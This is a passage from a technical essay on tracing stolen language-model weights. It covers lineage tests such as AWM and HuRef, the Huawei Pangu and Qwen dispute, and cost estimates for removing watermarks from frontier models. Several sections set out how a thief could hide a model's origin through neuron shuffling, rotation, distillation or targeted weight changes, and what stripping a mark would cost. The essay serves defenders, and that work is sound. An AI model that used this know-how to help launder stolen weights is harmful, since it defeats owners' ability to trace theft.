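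The team tested 60 related pairs and 90 unrelated ones, and every related pair scored higher than every unrelated one. The hardest case of further training was Qwen2.5-Coder, which was made by training Qwen2.5 7B on another 5.5 trillion tokens. The published figures imply a similarity of about 38%, compared with at most 1.5% for unrelated models. Heavy pruning made the origin harder to trace, and Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta cut down from an 8B model, scored only about 4%. Calculating the similarity takes 30 seconds on a gaming GPU.

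AWM assumes that a thief can only reorder, rescale or flip the signs of the token table's columns. Zhu and colleagues describe a general rotation, which goes beyond these changes, so AWM's alignment step would probably fail on it.

### Patterns across layers and the Pangu dispute

The best-known accusation of this kind relied on a much cruder comparison. On June 30, 2025, Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Within days, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted the analysis in which Yoon and colleagues argued that Huawei had made the model by upcycling Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B. Upcycling turns an ordinary model into a mixture-of-experts model by copying its feed-forward layers into several experts and then training further.

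Yoon and colleagues measure how widely the weights are spread in each layer. For layer *l*, they take the standard deviation *σ<sub>l</sub>* of all the weights in one type of attention matrix, and rescale the sequence of values:

*s<sub>l</sub>* = (*σ<sub>l</sub>* − mean of all *σ*) / (standard deviation of all *σ*)

The method computes the correlation between the two models' sequences for each of four types of attention matrix. For a 32-layer model such as Llama 2 7B, the four sequences reduce billions of weights to 128 numbers.

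The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5 14B ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927, while most other pairs of models fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The feed-forward layers also had similar patterns, as did a model that Alibaba is known to have upcycled from one of its own. zhangxinyue (2025) reported on the news site TMTPost that the post also cited a copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's published code.

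Huawei denied the claim on July 5. Its Noah's Ark Lab said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The lab said it had trained Pangu from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend chips. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reported that the lab acknowledged using open-source code for some basic components. That could explain the copyright notice. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder noted that an archived copy was still available.

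The correlation is suspicious, but it is weak evidence of descent. A few dozen values that change smoothly from layer to layer can easily correlate by chance. The sequences 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2, 3, 5, 6 have a correlation of 0.99 because both rise. When Zeng and colleagues ran this test on their 150 pairs, even descendants with almost no further training scored only about 1.5 standard deviations above the average unrelated pair. With false alarms limited to 1%, the test found 45 of the 60 descendants, including 8 of the 10 upcycled models.

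Models can also share a pattern because their developers built them similarly. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared more than 110 pairs of models, including different sizes from the same series, such as Qwen2.5 3B and 7B. The models in such a pair share a design and training recipe, but neither started from the other's weights. On the standard-deviation test, these pairs' scores overlapped heavily with those of pairs from different developers. Yoon and colleagues themselves found correlations of up to 0.9 within the Qwen family. A developer who borrowed Qwen's published design and code might end up with a similar pattern, although this wouldn't obviously produce a match as close as Pangu's.

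Chen and colleagues propose a measure of their own, based on singular values. For each matrix they compute

*t* = √(*σ*<sub>1</sub>² + *σ*<sub>2</sub>² + …)

where the *σ*s are now the singular values, and they correlate the sequence of *t* across layers. They report that this separates unrelated models, models from the same series and models with a shared base better than earlier tests do. But *t* is also the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If the weights average about zero, as they normally do, *t* is just the standard deviation multiplied by a constant, and the constant drops out of the correlation. On attention matrices the two tests are therefore almost the same, and the improvement probably comes from including the feed-forward matrices. For closely related models, the team also compares the directions of the singular vectors, which carry much more information.

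Huawei says it trained Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, and Yoon and colleagues conclude that their fingerprint can survive that much training. Their reasoning is circular because it assumes that Pangu came from Qwen, which is the point in dispute. A test that matches individual neurons or columns would be far more convincing, and anyone can run one because Huawei has published the weights. AWM identified all ten upcycled models it was tried on.

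### What a match proves

Miqu, the watermarked Mistral model that leaked in January 2024, is a clearer case. Zhu and colleagues compared it with Llama 2 70B and again got a p-value too small to represent. Two other models with the same architecture, Llama 3.1 70B and Palmyra-Fin, gave p-values of 0.57 and 0.54. Miqu and Llama 2 70B therefore share an ancestor, but determining which came first requires release dates and training records because the test doesn't show it.

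This creates a problem for an owner who built on a public model. Every other model built on Llama 2 70B would match Miqu too, even if its developer had never seen Mistral's weights. The owner would have to subtract the public weights from both models and compare the differences. If fine-tuning changed the weights by only a few per cent, the comparison depends on that small change, which further training will obscure sooner than it would obscure a match between the full weights.

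An owner also can't use lineage detection to identify which customer leaked a model if every customer received the same weights. Putting a different watermark in each customer's copy makes this possible, as long as the watermark is still detectable in the leaked copy.

Some tests wrongly indicate shared ancestry when models only have similar training data. In an experiment by Zeng and colleagues, REEF, a 2024 method that compares models' internal signals as they process text, gave several unrelated pairs a similarity above 95%. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) compared true descendants with models of different origin that had gone through the same further training. It concluded that the results of existing methods largely followed the subject matter of the text. Its own test, which checks for traces of the random starting weights, still worked on Llama 2 7B models after 5 million to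 500 billion tokens of further training.

### The cost of hiding ancestry

The table shows the results for further training. Detection figures for HuRef, standard deviations and AWM are given at a false alarm rate of 1% on unrelated pairs.

| Test | Pairs of models | Descendants found | Heaviest further training survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuRef, tested by Zeng and colleagues | 150 | 52 of 60 | 700 billion tokens |
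| Standard deviations, tested by Zeng and colleagues | 150 | 45 of 60 | At least 500 billion, but in only 3 of 10 cases |
| Centred residual signatures, Thakur and Khoury | 10 | 3 of 3 | 500 billion |
| Neuron matching, Zhu and colleagues | 210 | 69 of 69 | 750 billion |
| AWM, Zeng and colleagues | 150 | 60 of 60 | 5.5 trillion |

(The 700 billion and 750 billion both refer to Llemma, whose training the two teams count differently.)

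Ordinary further training is thus a very expensive way to hide a model's origin. AWM still worked after further training on 5.5 trillion tokens, 2.75 times as many as Meta used to train Llama 2 7B. Training a model with seven billion weights on that many tokens would cost about half a million dollars at the H800 speed and price assumed earlier, compared with 77 cents for the fine-tuning that hid most of the green-list mark. However, the developers did this further training to improve their models and had no reason to disguise them.

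An attacker who knows the test can change the weights specifically to defeat it. Thakur and Khoury tried this on small networks, lowering the lineage score while keeping the outputs close to the original. Lowering the score to that of an unrelated network raised the error by 1.5%, and lowering it safely below that raised the error by 12%. It is unknown whether this works as well on a large language model. As with watermarks, how much ordinary training a test survives is a poor guide to how well it would withstand a targeted attack.

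Distillation into a new network defeats all these tests because the new network starts from fresh random weights and inherits none of the stolen ones. In Thakur and Khoury's experiments, such copies scored 0.002, the same as unrelated models.

If the stolen model has *N* weights and the new one has *N*<sub>s</sub>, the operation counts used earlier give a cost ratio for *R* tokens of

(6*N*<sub>s</sub> + 2*N*)*R* / (6*ND*)

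Training a new model of the same size on the stolen model's probabilities, with as many tokens as the original, takes 133% of the compute used to train the original. A model half the size takes 83%. The probabilities carry more information than plain text, so the new model may well need fewer tokens. With a tenth as many, a full-sized copy takes about 13% of the original compute, which is still tens of thousands of times the compute needed to remove most marks.

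| Way of hiding ancestry | Share of Llama 2 7B's training compute | What it defeats |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling neurons | About zero | Direct cosine similarity and the order-based neuron test |
| Rotation with new normalisation weights | Less than a billionth | Those two, HuRef and probably centred residual signatures and AWM |
| 750 billion more tokens | 37.5% | Often the standard-deviation test, but not neuron matching |
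| Distillation into a new network of the same size, with equal tokens | 133% | Every weight comparison |

Distillation might not remove a text watermark, however. Gu and colleagues used distillation to put the green-list mark into a model, and a new network that imitates a marked model's word choices should pick up the same preferences. Hiding a model's origin would then be harder if its owner could check for a text watermark as well as compare weights.

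### When the owner can't get the weights

All of these comparisons need the suspect model's weights. A thief who publishes the model makes them available, but one who runs it privately or sells online access does not. A court might order the operator to hand over the weights, but the owner would then have to check that they belong to the model behind the service, for instance by comparing the service's outputs with those the supplied weights produce.

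Without access to a suspect model's weights, the owner has to rely on its outputs. A trigger mark or a text watermark can help identify the model if it has survived, and some tests need no mark. *Unveiling Hidden Model Fingerprints in API-protected LLMs* (2026) describes a test based on the vector space that a model's outputs occupy, which is particular to that model. Llama 2 7B, for example, computes 32,000 token scores from 4,096 numbers, so its scores can vary in only 4,096 independent directions, which its output layer determines. A service that returns only text, without token scores or probabilities, gives the owner much less information.

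*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) relies on the order of the training data. Models tend to memorize their most recent training examples best, so a descendant's predictions should correlate slightly with the order of the examples used to train the owner's model. If the owner shuffled the data randomly before training, an independent model's predictions should correlate with that order only by chance, and the owner can calculate an exact false-alarm rate. The owner must have kept the training data and its order. The tests also need either a lot of text from the suspect model or several retrained models to compare it with, so they take far more computation than AWM, which runs in 30 seconds with both sets of weights.

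## Estimating the ratio for a frontier language model

The largest language model from which researchers are known to have removed a watermark has 13 billion parameters. Frontier models are far larger, so any estimate for them must be extrapolated from experiments on smaller models. The obvious starting point is the experiment on Llama 2 7B, in which training on 8.2 million tokens of web text hid most of a text watermark.

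### Published and estimated inputs

The ratio of removal compute to training compute is 6*NR*/*C*, where *N* is the number of active weights, *R* is the number of removal tokens and *C* is the training compute. Using *C* makes it unnecessary to convert reinforcement learning into tokens, because compute figures usually include it. Epoch AI's definition of training compute, which Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* reproduces, covers both pre-training and fine-tuning.

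| Model | Training compute (operations) | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Calculated from published weights and tokens |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Below 10<sup>26</sup> | Stated by their developer, Anthropic |
| Grok 4 | About 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Estimated by Epoch AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Nearly 10<sup>27</sup> | New York Times figure |

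DeepSeek-V3 dates from December 2024 and is small by frontier standards, but its developers published everything needed for the estimate. The Claude figure comes from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's disclosures. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, adds that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning. Epoch AI describes the training run for xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known. That may be out of date, because Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites the higher New York Times figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

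Estimates of training compute for closed models can be badly wrong. Epoch AI's most confident estimates have a 90% interval of a factor of three in either direction, and its most speculative ones a factor of 31, according to Our World in Data. When a developer reveals too little, Epoch AI sometimes infers a language model's compute from its benchmark scores. This method will tend to overestimate compute for developers that train unusually efficiently. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says people often overestimate the compute behind the company's models, 机器之心 reports.

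The worked example uses a reference model with one trillion active weights and 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training, which puts it between Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra. This corresponds to 100 trillion training tokens. The number of weights and the amount of compute are both assumptions, and the number of weights is less certain. In the backslashN thread, commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active weights and 60 training tokens per weight. His guess implies 7.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which fits Anthropic's statement because he revised the guess in response to it.

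### Three cases for the reference model

The reference model has 143 times as many active weights as Llama 2 7B. If the number of removal tokens doesn't depend on model size, *R* stays at 8.2 million. If it grows with the square root of size, *R* is 12 times as large, and if it grows in proportion to size, *R* is 143 times as large. Each removal token takes 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations. The costs assume the same H800 speed and price as before.

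| | Same tokens at every size (*a* = 0) | Square root of size (*a* = 0.5) | Proportional to size (*a* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal tokens | 8.2 million | 98 million | 1.2 billion |
| Operations | 4.9 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 5.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 7.0 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| Share of training compute | 0.08 millionths | 1 millionth | 12 millionths |
| GPU-hours | 55 | 660 | 7,900 |
| Rental cost | $110 | $1,300 | $16,000 |

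At the same price, training the model would cost about $1.35 billion. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, using Epoch AI's data, shows a lower cost for the most expensive runs to date, in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Those estimates count only hardware depreciation and energy, which together usually cost less than renting the hardware. Dividing the rental cost of removal by a training cost estimated this way would therefore overstate the ratio.

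The next table gives the ratio, in millionths, for the reference model and two others.

| Model | Active weights | *a* = 0 | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 0.55 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Opus 4, by Nesov's guess | 450 billion | 0.30 | 2.4 | 20 |
| Reference model | 1 trillion | 0.08 | 1.0 | 12 |

The ratio for Llama 2 7B was 4.1 millionths. At *a* = 1, the reference model and Opus 4 have higher ratios because Meta trained Llama 2 7B on 286 tokens per weight, compared with 100 for the reference model and 60 for Opus 4 in this estimate. A large model can therefore have a higher ratio than a small one if it was trained on fewer tokens per weight, but all of these ratios are tiny.

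Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If developers increase weights and tokens by the same factor, a year's growth cuts the ratio by 55% at *a* = 0 and by 33% at *a* = 0.5. The compute needed for removal still grows, by a factor of 2.2 at *a* = 0 and 3.3 at *a* = 0.5. Individual models can depart from the trend. For example, Epoch AI found that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

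### Which input matters most

The figure of 8.2 million tokens is for hiding most of a mark from an owner who tests single short passages. An owner who combines many passages may still detect it, and the green-list results on web text allow a crude estimate of how much training would prevent that. The gap between the detection and false-alarm rates fell from 30 percentage points after 500 steps to 17 after 2,500. If every further fivefold increase in training shrank the gap by the same proportion, reducing it to three points would take about 680 times the original 500 steps, or 5.6 billion tokens.

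That is a long way to extrapolate from two points, each measured on 100 samples. The falling learning rate in those runs also makes the guess too high. It does show how much depends on what counts as removal:

| Input | Range | Change in the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Removal tokens for Llama 2 7B | 8.2 million to 5.6 billion | 680-fold |
| Exponent *a* | 0 to 1 | 143-fold |
| Training compute | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> to 1.8 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 9-fold |
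| Active weights, with compute fixed | 0.5 to 2 trillion | 4-fold at *a* = 0, 16-fold at *a* = 1 |
| Using total instead of active weights as the model's size | 8 trillion instead of 1 trillion | None at *a* = 0, 8-fold at *a* = 1 |

The last row matters because a frontier model is probably a mixture of experts, and no experiment has shown whether the number of tokens needed to remove its watermark would scale with its total or its active weights. The factor of eight comes from Nesov's guess.

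Better information about closed models would therefore improve the estimate only a little. The large uncertainties come from the removal experiments, and researchers could reduce them with open models of modest size.

With the stricter standard of removal and *a* = 0.5, the reference model would need 67 billion removal tokens. Removal would then take 0.07% of the model's training compute and cost about $900,000. With *a* = 1, it would take 0.8% and cost $11 million, or 6% and $86 million if total weights set the number of tokens. The comparisons between model sizes did not support an *a* as high as 1, so the estimates that use it are more like upper bounds than forecasts. Even the highest is below the 10% of training cost that Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker would accept.

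### Repairing what reinforcement learning added

Gloaguen's team used a version of Llama 2 7B that had only been pre-trained. Their removal run trained it on web text, which resembles its pre-training data, so there was little for the run to damage. A frontier model gets much of its value from later training, and a similar run could damage what it learned there.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that reinforcement learning teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. This training doesn't affect pre-training loss, which measures how well the model predicts text before that stage. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pre-training loss (0.904, 0.904 and 0.902), but 机器之心 reports that they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which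 combines many benchmarks into one score. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

The difference between GPT-4o and o3 is 22 points. The difference between Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, and the strongest model Anthropic was using internally that November is 16 points. So if removing the watermark erased everything that reinforcement learning had added, the thief could lose more than several months of progress at the frontier.

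It is unknown whether removal would do that much harm. Gloaguen and colleagues left reinforcement learning out of their tests because it is more complex than supervised fine-tuning and less common among people who modify open models. One reason for concern is that a removal run could easily change the weights more than the training that gave the model its most valuable skills. Reinforcement learning changed the weights of Olmo 3 7B by only about 0.1%, while 500 steps on web text probably changed Llama's by about 1%. The size of the change is a poor guide to damage, though, and the larger models in the forgetting experiments lost less of their general ability from the same fine-tuning.

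The cheaper way for the thief to repair the stolen model is to fine-tune it on good example answers, which the model can write itself. Generating a billion tokens and training on them would take 8 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations and cost about $18,000. This cost depends on how many skills need repair and not directly on the size of the original training run, so it becomes a smaller share of the training cost as runs grow.

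But a model with a text watermark would write watermarked answers, and training on them would tend to restore the mark. Another model's answers avoid this, but they would be worse if that model is weaker. So a text watermark may cost more to remove from a frontier model than the three cases suggest, because the best source of repair data also carries the mark. No one seems to have measured this effect, and it wouldn't apply to a trigger mark, which doesn't change ordinary answers.

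The expensive way to repair the model is to repeat some of the reinforcement learning. Suppose reinforcement learning took a fifth of the reference model's training compute and the thief has to redo a tenth of that. The repair then takes 2% of the training compute and costs $27 million, about 1,700 times the cost of removal at *a* = 1. This cost does grow in proportion to training, or at least to the reinforcement learning part of it. If repair works like this, the cost ratio stops falling as models grow, whatever the value of *a*.

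Computing power might not be the main obstacle. Reinforcement learning takes place in environments, which are sets of tasks with rules for scoring the answers, and Anthropic runs thousands of them, according to 机器之心. Someone who stole only the weights would have to build substitutes for these environments and for private examples written by experts. A thief with the resources to do that could probably train a respectable model without the stolen weights.

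The thief therefore has a reason to train as gently as possible, or to accept some risk that the watermark survives.

### Marks the thief can't test for

The attacker that Zhang and colleagues describe doesn't know which layers contain the watermark. Without the owner's test for the watermark, an attacker who tries to remove it can measure how useful the model still is, but can't tell whether the watermark is gone.

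The natural precaution is to train for longer. A hundredfold margin at *a* = 0.5 raises the removal cost from $1,300 to about $130,000 and the ratio to 0.01%. The thief chooses this factor, so it doesn't grow with the training run unless removal does. The main drawback is the extra damage, since a hundred times as much training on web text gives the model many more chances to lose its later skills.

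If a model carries several text watermarks, a single training run on broad text weakens them all at once, so the cost of removal depends on the most durable one. Combining a text watermark with a trigger mark raises the cost more, because the two respond to different training data and the thief has to pay for both kinds of removal. The two costs simply add, and since each is small, the total is still small.

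Using several marks does make the thief less certain that all of them are gone. If each of five marks has a 90% chance of being gone, and the chances are independent, all five are gone only 59% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because one training run acts on all the marks and the chances are therefore unlikely to be fully independent. Still, a thief who doesn't know how many marks there are can't be sure when it is safe to stop.

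Adding more marks raises the risk of a false alarm. With twenty independent tests that each have a 1% chance of flagging an unrelated model, the chance that at least one flags it is 18%. Keeping the overall rate near 1% requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.05% per test, which makes a weakened mark harder to detect. Four or five marks of different kinds are probably more useful than dozens of similar ones.

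### The cluster

The rental costs in the three cases assume that the thief pays only for the hours the GPUs spend on arithmetic. That is unrealistic for a model that needs hundreds of GPUs just to hold its weights. If the reference model has eight trillion weights in total, they take up 16 terabytes at 16 bits each, which fills 200 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Full fine-tuning would need ten times as many GPUs, or about 2,000.

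On 2,000 GPUs, the 55 GPU-hours of the cheapest case would take less than two minutes. Loading the model and getting the software to work would take much longer. Renting the cluster for one day costs $96,000, nearly 900 times as much as the 55 GPU-hours alone. LoRA would need little more than the 200 GPUs, which would cost about $10,000 a day, though it weakened text watermarks more slowly.

The size of the cluster grows with the total number of weights, while training compute grows roughly with the square of model size when developers also add data. The cost of renting the cluster therefore falls relative to the cost of training as models get larger. For the reference model, renting the cluster for one day costs 0.007% as much as training.

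This is still a practical barrier for some thieves. A lone employee with a copied file would struggle to rent 2,000 connected GPUs without attracting attention, and would need rare skills to use them. A government or a rival AI company already has the GPUs and the skills. It would also need much of the same equipment to run the stolen model for many users, so removing the mark would add even less to its costs than the price of renting the GPUs.

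### What this means for a laboratory

A laboratory shouldn't rely on a watermark to identify a capable thief who expects one. In most of the cases worked out here, removing the watermark costs between a few thousand dollars and about a million, while training the model costs more than a billion. This conclusion could change only if repairing the model after removal cost tens of millions. That cost depends on how fragile the model's skills are, which the owner doesn't control and nobody has measured.

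Compute rules are unlikely to help either. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold for a frontier model at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and Anthropic wants large developers' obligations to begin at 10<sup>25</sup>, 机器之心 reports. Removal at *a* = 1 takes 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, less than a thousandth of the lower figure, so a regulator watching for large training runs would not notice it.

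Most people with a leaked model aren't that capable, however, and many won't suspect that it has a watermark. Someone who quantizes the model to run on a smaller machine and posts it online will usually leave the mark in place, since quantization hardly affects text watermarks. According to Mistral, its leaked model was quantized and still watermarked. The cost of removal doesn't matter for leaks like that one, because nobody tries to remove the mark.

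To trace such a leak to a person, the laboratory has to plant a different mark in each recipient's copy before handing over the weights, and record who received which mark. Planting a mark takes minutes on a small model and should be affordable even on a very large one. The laboratory should also check a leaked copy as soon as it appears, before others fine-tune it or merge it with another model.

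Marking a model only when it is released or delivered leaves the copies most worth stealing unmarked. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic had at least three unreleased internal models, including the strongest one it was using, according to 机器之心. A thief who takes an unmarked internal version has no watermark to remove, and one who also takes a marked version can compare the two or use the unmarked one. Laboratories that want marks to work against insiders therefore have to mark internal copies too, and store the clean originals and secret keys separately.

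Watermarks work better alongside lineage detection than alone. Lineage detection compares the models' weights, which still works after much more ordinary training than a watermark can survive, while watermarks can be detected through an online service. A thief who knows about all of these methods can counter each one for a small part of the training cost, but will leave evidence if they miss any.

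All these methods work only after the theft. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30, 2026 that the company would delay pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks and put the effort into weight security and alignment, 机器之心 reports. On the figures here, that is a sensible priority. Preventing theft of the weights protects nearly the whole cost of training, while removing a watermark costs a thief who knows to look for it perhaps a thousandth of that amount.
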